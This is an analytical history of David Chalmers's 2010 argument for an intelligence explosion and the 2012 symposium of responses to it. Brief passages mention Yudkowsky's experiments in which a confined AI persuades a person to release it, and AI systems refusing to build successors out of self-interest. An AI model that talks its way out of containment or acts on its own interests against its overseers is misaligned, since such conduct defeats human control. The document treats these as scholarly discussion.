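Chalmers thanked six people for comments on the paper. Vassar and Carl Shulman belonged to the circle of the Singularity Institute, where Shulman later became a researcher. The other four came from universities: Hofstadter, the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Drew McDermott, and the philosopher Ole Koksvik. Hutter had also spoken at the Summit, where The New Atlantis photographed him and Chalmers taking questions together during a break. McDermott became one of the paper's firmest critics in 2012.

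The list doesn't show what any of them changed, but Chalmers did make corrections between the draft and the printed article. The clearest example is a small one: he changed the year in which Vinge introduced the term "singularity" from 1993 to 1983.

The footnotes are better evidence of who influenced Chalmers. In the section on giving AI good values, he referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document from the Singularity Institute, and wrote that it covered most of the same issues "in much more depth". He also cited Yudkowsky's experiments in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. On personal identity, he acknowledged the strong influence of the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, and said much of his discussion simply extended Parfit's treatment of teletransportation to uploading. On consciousness, he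 relied mainly on his own earlier work.

In another footnote, Chalmers acknowledged, as he would again in 2012, that others had already discussed his main themes, especially in nonacademic circles. He said he hoped to explore and "perhaps" strengthen their foundations. He was therefore writing as a sympathetic critic, hoping to find the best version of an argument that the singularitarians already had.

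## The 2010 article's argument for an intelligence explosion

In the article's opening statement, the argument has only two steps: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Good's reasoning covers only the move from AI+ to AI++, since it begins with a machine that already surpasses people. Chalmers therefore split the claim that there will be AI+ into two, which gave him three premises:

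1. **Equivalence.** Before long, there will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. **Extension.** If there is AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. **Amplification.** If there is AI+, then soon afterwards there will be AI++, which exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

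It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Every line, including the conclusion, carries the qualification "absent defeaters".

### Time limits, a forecast and the word "defeater"

Chalmers didn't think the exact time limits mattered much, so he stipulated that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", which he still counted as roughly within centuries. He thought "within years" was also a reasonable reading of "soon after", and knew some people expected the last step to take days. He chose the longer limits because they were conservative and still made the conclusion interesting.

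Chalmers himself wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, or by about 2040, but he put the probability of its arriving before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". Many singularitarians expected it much sooner. Yudkowsky's 1996 article had predicted a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil's 2005 book had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted Kurzweil's date because it relied on estimates of when people could emulate a whole brain, which he believed most neuroscientists considered too optimistic. He gave no calculation for his own estimate, so it is best read as an informed guess, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

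A defeater only stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have, so the argument depends heavily on the link between capacity and action. Chalmers assumed that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. If he can show that people or machines can make a more intelligent system, he can therefore conclude that, absent defeaters, they will.

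Chalmers admitted in a footnote that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it is blurry. Suppose an AI+ knows how to design its successor, but the successor needs more chips than the world can make. The shortage could count as a lack of capacity, which would make the amplification premise false, or as a defeater, which would leave the premise intact. Chalmers thought the choice made little difference for his purposes. But it matters for judging how likely AI++ is, because counting practical difficulties as defeaters protects the premises without making AI++ any more likely.

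### Emulating a brain or repeating evolution

Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. One relies on emulation, which he defined, following a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, as simulating a system's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument is:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate it.
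3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers defined a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be one, and he saw no reason for the brain to be an exception. To support the second step, he argued that people can in principle simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as they like, and that doing this for any machine would emulate it. This argument supports the possibility of emulation but doesn't give a date. For the date, he relied on the steady growth of knowledge about biological machines and on his generous allowance of centuries. In 2012, he added what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allowed another century for any remaining structure that mattered and a third for the body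 and its environment.

Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Ned Block had all raised objections to machine intelligence that apply to this argument. Chalmers had answered several of them elsewhere, so here he mostly tried to show that his argument did not depend on those answers. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, and Dreyfus thought the brain does not work by following symbolic rules. Even if either is right, the brain could still be mechanical. People could then build an artificial system that uses the same processes, and the argument does not require an AI to be an ordinary computer.

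Searle and Block had objected that a machine might behave just like a person and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers set this objection aside by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is entirely a matter of behaviour. This is reasonable, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. It also means that consciousness, Chalmers's own specialism, has almost no role in his case for an intelligence explosion.

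Chalmers thought the most important remaining opponent was a Cartesian dualist who believes that a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways no artificial system could reproduce. He was sympathetic to some forms of dualism, as readers of *The Conscious Mind* might expect, but he saw little evidence for one this strong. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he wrote, there is little reason to think its role could not be emulated. He did not consider the matter entirely settled, because people know so little about the brain and consciousness.

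The other argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. An opponent might reply that evolution had supernatural help, enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Chalmers tried to isolate such replies by rewording the starting point to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in supernatural help or extraordinary luck must then reject the starting point, which he thought remained plausible. But the rewording doesn't answer the reply about complexity, because a mechanical history could still be too complex for people to match within centuries. Chalmers demoted this argument in 2012 because commentators worried about complexity and luck.

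Chalmers also acknowledged that AI forecasts had a poor record. The pioneers of direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution had all made optimistic predictions, and disappointment had followed. Because many of these predictions had not been obviously unreasonable, he thought their failure should make people reassess their beliefs. He still thought the balance of considerations "distinctly" favoured the eventual possibility of AI.

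### From AI to AI+

Chalmers supported the extension premise with an idea from his Summit talk, extendible methods, which are methods that people can easily improve. He argued that if AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will produce AI+. He thought this followed from the definition of "extendible", so the only open question was whether AI will come from such a method.

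Chalmers's evidence was the history of software. People have improved almost every program ever written, and new computing products soon make old ones obsolete. If people write an AI directly, they should be able to improve the program. If they produce one by machine learning or artificial evolution, they should be able to improve the learning algorithm or the evolutionary process, and run it for longer.

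Emulation best supports the equivalence premise but causes the most trouble for the extension premise because, as Chalmers had told the Summit, a better emulation of a brain is only a more faithful copy. He replied that emulation would soon help people find an extendible method. Emulated brains on fast hardware, or in large groups, might create AI+ much sooner than we could. Researchers might also modify the emulations to make them more intelligent, or study them to learn how thinking works. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about the success of future research, and the history of software supports it much less than it supports the claim that people can improve a program they already have.

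The step that Chalmers took to be true by definition also has a gap. An AI only has to match an average human, but an AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one. People might easily improve a method so that it made more intelligent systems, but run out of improvements somewhere between an average person and Einstein. The method would then be extendible without producing an AI+. In 2012, Chalmers wrote that for this premise "small finite extendibility is enough", but whether it is enough depends on how large the improvements are compared with the range of human intelligence.

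In the article, Chalmers considered the related possibilities that human intelligence might be at or near a maximum, or that our ability to create intelligence might run out at exactly our own level. He found neither very plausible, though he didn't exclude them. A limit between the average human and the best would be a similar coincidence, so the gap probably doesn't defeat the argument.

People might also reach AI+ without first building a human-level machine, by enhancing their own brains with genetic engineering, drugs, surgery, education or implants. Chalmers added the possibility of placing the brain in an ever more sophisticated environment, drawing on his 1998 paper with the philosopher Andy Clark on the "extended mind", the idea that tools outside the head can be part of a person's mind. He set the baseline for human intelligence at current human standards and counted anyone whose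 cognitive system has nonbiological parts as artificial, so a person with a good enough implant would be an AI+. He expected such enhancement to be at best a first stage, because biological processing is probably limited in speed and the brain's architecture may impose other limits.

### The induction from AI+ to AI++

The case for the amplification premise is Good's argument in a more exact form. Let $AI_1$ be the first AI+ and $AI_0$ its creator, which may be human or artificial. Let $\delta$ be the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers called one system *significantly* more intelligent than another if the difference is at least $\delta$. Then $AI_2$ is a system that $AI_1$ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than $AI_1$, and so on for $AI_3$, $AI_4$ and the rest. The argument is:

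1. If there is AI+, there is an $AI_1$.
2. For every $n$ above 0, if there is an $AI_n$, then absent defeaters there will be an $AI_{n+1}$.
3. If there is an $AI_n$ for every $n$, there will be AI++.

This is a mathematical induction, a proof that something holds for the first member of a series and that if it holds for one member, it holds for the next. The first line is true by definition. For the second, Chalmers assumed that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator can create. Since $AI_0$ could create $AI_1$, $AI_1$ can create a system whose intelligence exceeds its own by at least $\delta$, and absent defeaters it will. The same reasoning then applies to that new system, $AI_2$.

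The fixed minimum step matters because a series can keep rising forever without passing a certain level. If each machine only had to be a little more intelligent than the last, the gains could shrink so quickly that the series never reached AI++. Requiring a step of at least $\delta$ every time rules this out. Chalmers reminded a critic of this in 2012.

Chalmers first defined $\delta$ as a difference but suggested that it could also be a ratio, with AI++ defined as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If the human level is 1, adding 0.1 per generation takes 990 generations to reach 100, whereas multiplying by 1.1 takes 49.

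The induction does not establish how long a generation lasts. To justify "soon after", Chalmers added the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains, so later steps should take much less time than the step from humans to AI+. He also noted that the series could in principle start below the human level, with a simple system able to improve itself. His example was the "Gödel machine", a theoretical design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that nobody had yet implemented.

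### The proportionality thesis

The second line of the induction depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He described it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. He noted that it might fail if, for example, a 10% increase in intelligence yielded only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

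The table compares that case with one in which every generation gains 10%. The human level is 1.

| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.83 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 106.72 | 1.21 |

With constant gains, intelligence after $n$ generations is $1.1^n$, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. With halving gains, it is

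$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21,$$

and it never passes that figure, however many generations there are.

Both series satisfy Good's argument as it stands, because every machine is more intelligent than its designer and designs a more intelligent one in turn, without end. Yet one series reaches a hundred times the human level, while the other levels off about a fifth above it. Whether there is an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much more intelligent each machine is than its designer, which Good doesn't specify.

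In an intermediate case, where the gains were 10%, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence would eventually pass every level, but it would take more than ten billion billion generations to reach 100. A defender of the singularity therefore needs the gains not to shrink too quickly, at least for a while.

Chalmers narrowed this assumption. The thesis has to hold only for one type of system that we can build and that can build more of its own type, for one value of $\delta$, and for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. With gains of 10% per generation and a target of 100 times the starting level, that takes 49 generations.

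He gave two reasons for believing even this much. First, he thought a 10% increase in intellectual capacities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next generation might gain much more than 10%. Second, small differences between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design. He gave the example of Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, who differs relatively little in ability from an average person but designs a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

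The Turing example is weak evidence. It suggests that a slightly better designer can produce a much better product, but the thesis requires the product to be a better *designer*, and Turing's computers could not design anything. Turing also drew on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, so the computer was not the product of his ability alone. The point about breakthroughs is more relevant, but later breakthroughs may be harder to find. Chalmers also argued that even if returns diminish, a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

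The thesis also depends on how intelligence is scaled. If successive machines score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on one scale, they rise by equal steps, but on a logarithmic scale the steps shrink and a fixed $\delta$ no longer exists. Chalmers accepted that almost any measure for which the argument succeeds can be rescaled into one for which it fails. He asked only for a measure close enough to our intuitive idea of intelligence. But that idea comes from comparing people and animals, and it gives little guidance on whether one superhuman machine is 10% more intelligent than another.

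In 2012, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible intelligences. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, is about the same claim, that artificial agents will become far more intelligent through recursive self-improvement.

### Programming ability in place of intelligence

Some people deny that intelligence exists, or that it is a single thing that can be compared across humans and machines. Many psychologists believe in a general intelligence, $g$, that correlates with many abilities in people, but the statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that $g$ is a statistical artefact. Even if $g$ is real, the correlations might not hold in machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument using a capacity that amplifies itself, $G$, and a capacity we care about, $H$, that increases with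 $G$.

Programming ability is his main example of $G$. It is plausible that people can write a program that programs better than they do, and that better programmers can create still better ones. $H$ might be some specific reasoning ability. If better programming ability brings better reasoning, an explosion in programming ability will produce one in reasoning too.

The formal version begins with parameters, which assign a positive number to each cognitive system. A parameter measures a capacity if it gives higher numbers to systems with more of that capacity. Chalmers then defined two ways one parameter, $G$, can track another, $H$, within a class of systems.

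- $G$ **strictly tracks** $H$ if, whenever system $a$ has more $G$ than system $b$, it exceeds $b$ in $H$ by at least the same ratio:

$$\frac{H(a)}{H(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

- $G$ **loosely tracks** $H$ if, for every level of $H$, there is some level of $G$ above which all systems exceed that level of $H$. There must also be some systems above it, so that the condition isn't met trivially.

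Suppose each tenfold increase in programming ability adds one point of reasoning ability. Programming ability then loosely tracks reasoning ability, because enough programming ability will produce any amount of reasoning ability. But the tracking is not strict, since a system with ten times the programming ability may have only slightly more reasoning ability.

Chalmers defined $G'(x)$ as the highest value of $G$ that system $x$ can give to a system it creates. He called $G$ self-amplifying, relative to us, if we can create systems with more $G$ than we have, and if $G$ strictly tracks $G'$ in the systems descended from us through ever-increasing values of $G$.

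For the proof, suppose our own programming ability is 1 and we can create a program, $AI_1$, with an ability of 1.1. $AI_1$ is 1.1 times as good at programming as we are, so by strict tracking, the best programmer it can create must be at least 1.1 times as good as the best we can create. We can create one with an ability of at least 1.1, so $AI_1$ can create one with an ability of at least $1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21$. By the same reasoning, the $n$th system has an ability of at least $1.1^n$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases. If $G$ also loosely tracks $H$, then $H$ grows without limit too.

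Strict tracking of $G'$ is the proportionality thesis applied to programming, so Chalmers still needed proportionate gains even though he had removed the assumption that there is a single thing called intelligence. The problem of scale also returns in a new form, because his definition only requires a parameter to put systems in the right order. If we relabel the members of the series that stops at 1.21 as 1.1, 1.21, 1.33, 1.46 and so on, their order stays the same but each label is now 10% above the last, so $G$ explodes while the machines barely improve. Chalmers mentioned a possible remedy in brackets, which is to require that degrees of $G$ correspond to degrees of the capacity. Without that requirement, an explosion in $G$ means very little, and the argument depends on whether $H$ increases with $G$.

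Loose tracking also allows a very slow increase. In the example where reasoning rises one point for each tenfold increase in programming, if programming improved by 10% per generation, reasoning would take about 24 generations to rise one point and about 2,400 to rise a hundred. $H$ would eventually pass every level, but few people would call that an explosion unless the generations were extremely short.

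Chalmers also weakened the requirements on $H$. $G$ doesn't have to track $H$, as long as it tracks the capacity to create systems that have $H$. In his example, good designers are not especially likely to be happy, but they might be able to design happy systems if they chose to. He also pointed out that the process only has to last long enough. If a hundredfold increase in $H$ required a thousandfold increase in $G$, gains in $G$ of 10% per generation would have to continue for 73 generations.

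The restatement shows that an explosion in one ability need not extend to others. Chalmers wrote that people care about the singularity because they care about capacities such as doing science, making weapons, taking over the world or bringing about peace. He thought the ability to do science was more likely to grow with a self-amplifying capacity than the ability to be happy was.

### Obstacles

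Chalmers summed up the analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Manifestation means that systems use their capacities. He sorted the obstacles to a singularity by these three elements.

Structural obstacles are those that would prevent self-amplification. One possibility is that human intelligence is already near the upper limit, but Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to a limit. Another is that more intelligent systems are possible but humans are unable to create them. Chalmers cited his arguments for AI and AI+ against this. He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

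A related worry is that designers who improve a system by small steps might get stuck, like a climber who only walks uphill and ends up on a minor peak, unable to get higher without first going down. Chalmers replied that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there is probably another way up. He added that designers can also spot a promising design that is far from the current one and go straight to it, which he called "hill-leaping". He allowed that some designs might be impossible to reach by either method, but he saw good reason to expect designers to get far beyond ordinary human capacities.

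**Correlation obstacles** would prevent an explosion in one ability from extending to the abilities people care about. Programming ability might increase greatly while the ability to solve scientific or social problems stays much the same. Chalmers called the strength of the correlations between such abilities a "substantive open question". He suspected that there would be enough correlations to make any explosion interesting, but he had little evidence for this beyond the suggestion that good designers could create systems with the other abilities.

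**Manifestation obstacles** are the defeaters, some of which are situational, such as a world war, an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology, or a shortage of resources. Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else they need, and that this one might too. He thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ would probably find new supplies.

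Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might lose enthusiasm for AI as it came closer, or governments might block it by legal, financial or military means, though he doubted they could do so indefinitely. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, either because people had designed them to be unwilling or because they worked out that a more intelligent successor was against their interests. Good had already imagined a machine too selfish to design its replacement.

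A believer in the singularity could reply that it takes only one AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent successors. Chalmers accepted that this might be right if such a system were the first AI+, but said that if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to control it and stop the process. He did not estimate how likely any of this was, so even someone who accepts all three premises cannot say whether AI++ is likely. Still, he thought it "far from obvious" that there would be defeaters, and concluded that people should take the singularity very seriously.

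### How the article improves on Good

Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine existed, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Chalmers showed that "unquestionably" was too strong, because the explosion follows only if the gains in intelligence stay large enough. He stated how large they have to be, for how long, and in what kind of system. He also gave arguments for expecting AI+, and restated the explosion argument so that it doesn't have to assume intelligence is a single quantity.

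A teacher in a Berkeley audience remarked that what applies to designing machines may also apply to teaching people, and in 2012 Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we teach someone to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as the original argument, yet hardly anyone would believe its conclusion.

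The proportionality thesis helps to explain why. A teacher who is 10% better than another probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may cause diminishing returns. It is also doubtful that we could train a superteacher at all, which corresponds to a doubt about reaching AI+. Chalmers noted that a defender of the intelligence explosion can say that designing AI is different in these respects. The defender then has to supply evidence, such as a measured relation between a system's capability and the capability of the systems it designs. Neither the article nor the reply contains such evidence.

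Chalmers took the core of the amplification premise from Good and the account of emulation from the report Bostrom co-wrote. His defence of the equivalence premise and the idea of extending the mind with technology came from his own earlier philosophy, and he could have written those parts without knowing of the Singularity Institute.

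## How the 2012 symposium was assembled and who wrote in it

In the spring of 2010, Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at the Tucson consciousness conference. At the conference's closing "end of consciousness" party, he and Uziel Awret agreed that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret recalled that they planned to ask philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, cognitive scientists, biologists and others for commentaries, and that Chalmers would reply.

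The plan for the symposium came from two people at an academic conference, not from the Singularity Institute, which had prompted Chalmers's New York talk. The journal had already run a symposium on an earlier Chalmers paper, "Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness". Chalmers answered its 26 commentaries, including one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*. Dennett also wrote for the singularity symposium, which had 26 commentaries too.

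People committed to the singularity did have some influence on the project. Awret thanked the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at the Singularity Institute, for "sound advice". Goertzel also contributed a commentary proposing a mildly superhuman "AI Nanny" that would delay the singularity until people understood it better. Awret didn't say what the advice was about, so it's unclear whether it affected the choice of authors.

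### Invited and submitted papers

The journal's managing editors printed a call for short commentaries and full-length papers responding to Chalmers's 2010 article after the article's references, for an issue planned for January 2012. They promised editorial review of every submission and said they might also send longer papers to outside referees.

The invited and submitted papers filled two issues. Awret didn't say which papers were invited, and elsewhere in his introduction he described the collection as "more than 20 solicited commentaries". Most of the authors were therefore probably invited, but for many of them there is no way to check.

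Awret's introduction lists 14 commentaries for the first issue and ten for the second, but the line-up then changed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (2012) moved to the second issue. Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart, who were on neither list, also appeared in that issue. They may have answered the open call, or Awret may have invited them late. Joseph Corabi was added as Susan Schneider's co-author. Each issue ended up with 13 commentaries, and Chalmers's reply closed the second.

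The first issue appeared around March 2012. Robin Hanson had posted his response online the previous July. In his Overcoming Bias post *Hutter on Singularity*, he judged Marcus Hutter's paper the best in the issue apart from his own.

The physicist Frank Tipler's paper argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. A Less Wrong reader, commenting on the post *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, called the paper terrible and asked whether the journal was peer-reviewed. Another replied that editors often solicit the papers for such symposia and correct them very little, but did not know whether that had happened here. The call for responses had not promised anyone outside review. According to Muehlhauser (2012), the journal also printed a faulty draft of Drew McDermott's paper after a misunderstanding between McDermott and the editors.

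### Authors who agreed and did not appear

While the symposium was being prepared, an announcement on Less Wrong listed eight people who had agreed to contribute. Dennett, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, McDermott and Ray Kurzweil did so, but the philosophers Ned Block and Paul Churchland, the science fiction writer Robert Sawyer, and Kevin Kelly did not. A commenter there, citing Chalmers's blog, added Hubert Dreyfus, who did not contribute either.

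It is unclear which Kevin Kelly had agreed. The commenter thought he was the philosopher known for work on Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. But the announcement named him alongside Kurzweil, which suggests he was the technology writer of the same name.

None of the five is on either of Awret's lists, so they had all dropped out by the time he wrote his introduction. He gave no reason, and Chalmers did not mention them when he listed the authors in his reply. They may have agreed long in advance and never delivered, which is common with invited papers. The editors could have rejected a paper, but that seems less likely with contributors this well known.

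Their absence made the symposium less critical than it might have been. Chalmers had named Block and Dreyfus in his article as opponents of machine intelligence, but neither answered him in the symposium. Sawyer would have been a different kind of loss because he is a novelist. Chalmers lists his books *Calculating God* and *Mindscan* in the article's references.

### Fields and stances

Chalmers listed the 28 authors of the 26 commentaries by field:

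| Field | Number | Authors |
|---|---:|---|
| Philosophy | 9 | Bostrom, Bringsjord, Brown, Corabi, Dainton, Dennett, Prinz, Schneider, Steinhart |
| AI research | 8 | Aleksander, Goertzel, Hutter, Kurzweil, McDermott, Schmidhuber, Shanahan, Yampolskiy |
| Writing | 2 | Broderick, McCorduck |
| Singularity Institute | 1 | Shulman |
| Cultural studies | 1 | Plotnitsky |
| Cybernetics | 1 | Heylighen |
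| Economics | 1 | Hanson |
| Mathematics | 1 | Voorhees |
| Neuroscience | 1 | Greenfield |
| Physics | 1 | Tipler |
| Psychiatry | 1 | Nunn |
| Psychology | 1 | Blackmore |

He also sorted the articles by their attitude to the singularity. He counted about four as wholeheartedly in favour, meaning that they endorse the claim that a singularity is likely, and about eleven as leaning that way or at least discussing the possibility sympathetically. He counted three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. The total is 25 because he did not classify Richard Brown's paper, which is about consciousness.

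Combining his two lists shows how the philosophers and the AI researchers divided:

| Stance | Articles | Philosophers | AI researchers | Other authors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Firmly for | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sympathetic | 11 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Firmly sceptical | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Not placed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **9** | **8** | **11** |

The AI researchers had stronger opinions than the philosophers. Five of the eight took a firm side, compared with only one of the nine philosophers. He was Bringsjord, a sceptic who also worked on AI.

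These numbers depend on who counts as a philosopher. Awret called Arkady Plotnitsky a philosopher and cultural theorist, and Pamela McCorduck a philosopher. He classed Francis Heylighen and Burton Voorhees as AI researchers. By his labels, six of the eleven philosophers are sympathetic, two are mildly sceptical and two are firmly sceptical, with Brown still unplaced. Of the ten AI researchers, three are firmly in favour, four are sympathetic and three are firmly sceptical. The main difference between the groups remains, because no philosopher is firmly in favour.

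"Sympathetic" is also a weak label, because an author could qualify just by discussing the possibility in a friendly way. Chalmers also sorted the articles by subject, and on his list only three of the nine philosophers wrote mainly about whether there will be a singularity or AI: Bostrom, Bringsjord and Prinz. Brown and Dennett wrote about consciousness, Corabi, Schneider and Barry Dainton about personal identity, and Steinhart about connections with theology. So four of the five sympathetic philosophers wrote mainly about something else. Someone can ask whether a person would survive uploading without having an opinion on how likely an intelligence explosion is.

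### How the nine philosophers came to write

Bostrom had the clearest earlier tie to the singularitarians. He ran the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote his commentary with a researcher from the Singularity Institute. Steinhart had also worked on related ideas before the symposium. For the other seven, the easiest connections to document are with Chalmers, Awret or the journal. Some of them may also have had contacts with transhumanist groups like the Extropians, since a philosophy paper wouldn't necessarily mention such contacts.

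Dennett is the best example of a contributor who wrote only because he was asked. He had agreed early, he had been arguing with Chalmers about consciousness for years, and he titled his paper "The Mystery of David Chalmers". He praised the article's "admirably forthright and clear style" (excerpted in *Chalmers’ Singularity* on the blog Man Without Qualities, 2012), but spent most of his ten pages on why Chalmers believes that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts. Chalmers found in the paper only one concrete objection to the singularity argument, and noted that Dennett thought people would do better to worry about their dependence on the Internet.

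Prinz may be a similar case. He had also agreed early, but he did engage with the argument, suggesting that if a singularity is likely, we are probably already simulated beings. An invitation is a good explanation of when he wrote, but it doesn't show whether he had thought about the subject before.

Brown's interest in the singularity came from Chalmers and predated the symposium, so it did not depend on an editor's invitation. He had blogged about Chalmers's CUNY talk in November 2009, five months before the party in Tucson.

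Dainton was interested in a related subject. Chalmers's article cites Dainton's 2008 book *The Phenomenal Self*, and Dainton's commentary defends the view that a person survives as long as their consciousness is continuous. He also examined at length whether we are already living in a simulation. His paper is 44 pages long, compared with three for McCorduck's, which suggests that he wasn't writing only because an editor had asked him to.

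Bringsjord knew Awret from work on machine consciousness. Both had contributed to an earlier collective review in the same journal, *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues), as had the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, another 2012 commentator. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argued that believers have neither rational nor empirical evidence and so rely on faith alone. An extended version with a third author, Paul Bello, appeared in a separate collection, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, with a reply by Vinge. Heylighen and Kurzweil replied to other papers in that collection, so the two projects drew on some of the same people.

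*Metaphysics of Uploading*, Schneider and Corabi's commentary for the symposium, is about whether an uploaded person survives. They returned to the question in a 2014 chapter, where they responded to Chalmers's objections. In 2016 Schneider also reprinted Chalmers's article in the second edition of her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*.

### What a solicited sample can show

These numbers can't be used to estimate what philosophers in general thought of the singularity, because nine people is a small sample and they were not chosen at random. Awret did not publish a list of everyone he asked, so there is no way to know how many declined or whether they were more sceptical. Philosophers who thought the subject silly would have had little reason to accept an invitation or answer the open call. Pigliucci, who had attacked the CUNY talk, did not contribute to the symposium, though he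 later published a critical chapter on uploading.

The sympathetic majority also depends on one or two people. Of the eight philosophers Chalmers placed, five were sympathetic. If Block and Dreyfus had both delivered sceptical papers, the count would have been five out of ten.

Personal networks probably affected the balance of opinion too. Chalmers had already cited or thanked eight of the 28 authors in his 2010 article. He cited Bostrom, Dainton, Hanson, Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and thanked Hutter, McDermott and Shulman for comments. Six of these eight were sympathetic or firmly in favour. Awret, by contrast, had written with Aleksander and Bringsjord, and he thanked Plotnitsky for "useful discussions" and Goertzel for advice. All of these except Goertzel were firm sceptics. A guest editor from another field might have assembled a symposium with quite a different balance.

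The sample is much more useful for testing Chalmers's argument than for measuring opinion, because an objection can be good even if few people hold it. Chalmers wanted sceptics to say which premise they rejected, but by his own count only three of the seven firm sceptics (Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky) engaged with his arguments in detail, which he called a partial success.

The symposium shows that established philosophers would write about the singularity in an academic journal if a respected colleague gave them an occasion. It is weaker evidence that the subject then spread beyond the people already involved. Broderick, a contributor and a veteran of the Extropians list, co-edited *Intelligence Unbound*, the 2014 book that contains both Schneider and Corabi's second paper and Pigliucci's critique. Awret edited a 2016 book that reprinted Chalmers's article again.

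## Objections to the explosion argument, from 2012 to 2026

Most of the sceptics in the 2012 symposium rejected Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, and paid less attention to what would happen afterwards. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published online in 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad granted human-level AI for the sake of argument and attacked the claim about growth in intelligence. Economists have since begun to estimate how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

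### Whether machines will reach the human level

Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, thought complexity might defeat both of Chalmers's arguments for human-level AI. The brain may be too complex to emulate in the time allowed, and evolution may have depended on more complexity than people can reproduce. According to Awret, Plotnitsky also denied that anyone can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale with any desired accuracy, which Chalmers had assumed when he argued that emulation is possible in principle.

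Chalmers replied that he had set his timescale in centuries to make his premises more plausible. He conceded that the history of evolution is far more complex than a brain, but people would only have to find some process that also produces intelligence, without re-enacting that history. His definition of emulation also gives him an answer about the smallest scales, because an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Engineers can likewise predict how a bridge will bend without simulating its atoms. Neither man could settle the remaining factual question of how much of the detail inside a neuron matters to thought.

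Three other critics thought AI would lack something essential because it only processes information. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield said it would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen said it would lack a body in an environment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn said it would lack culture. Chalmers answered that his argument never equates intelligence with information processing, and that readers could replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. A brain emulation should understand as much as a person does, people should be able to improve on it, and systems that understand more should be better at creating systems that understand still more. He added that to provide a body and culture, designers could put an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain.

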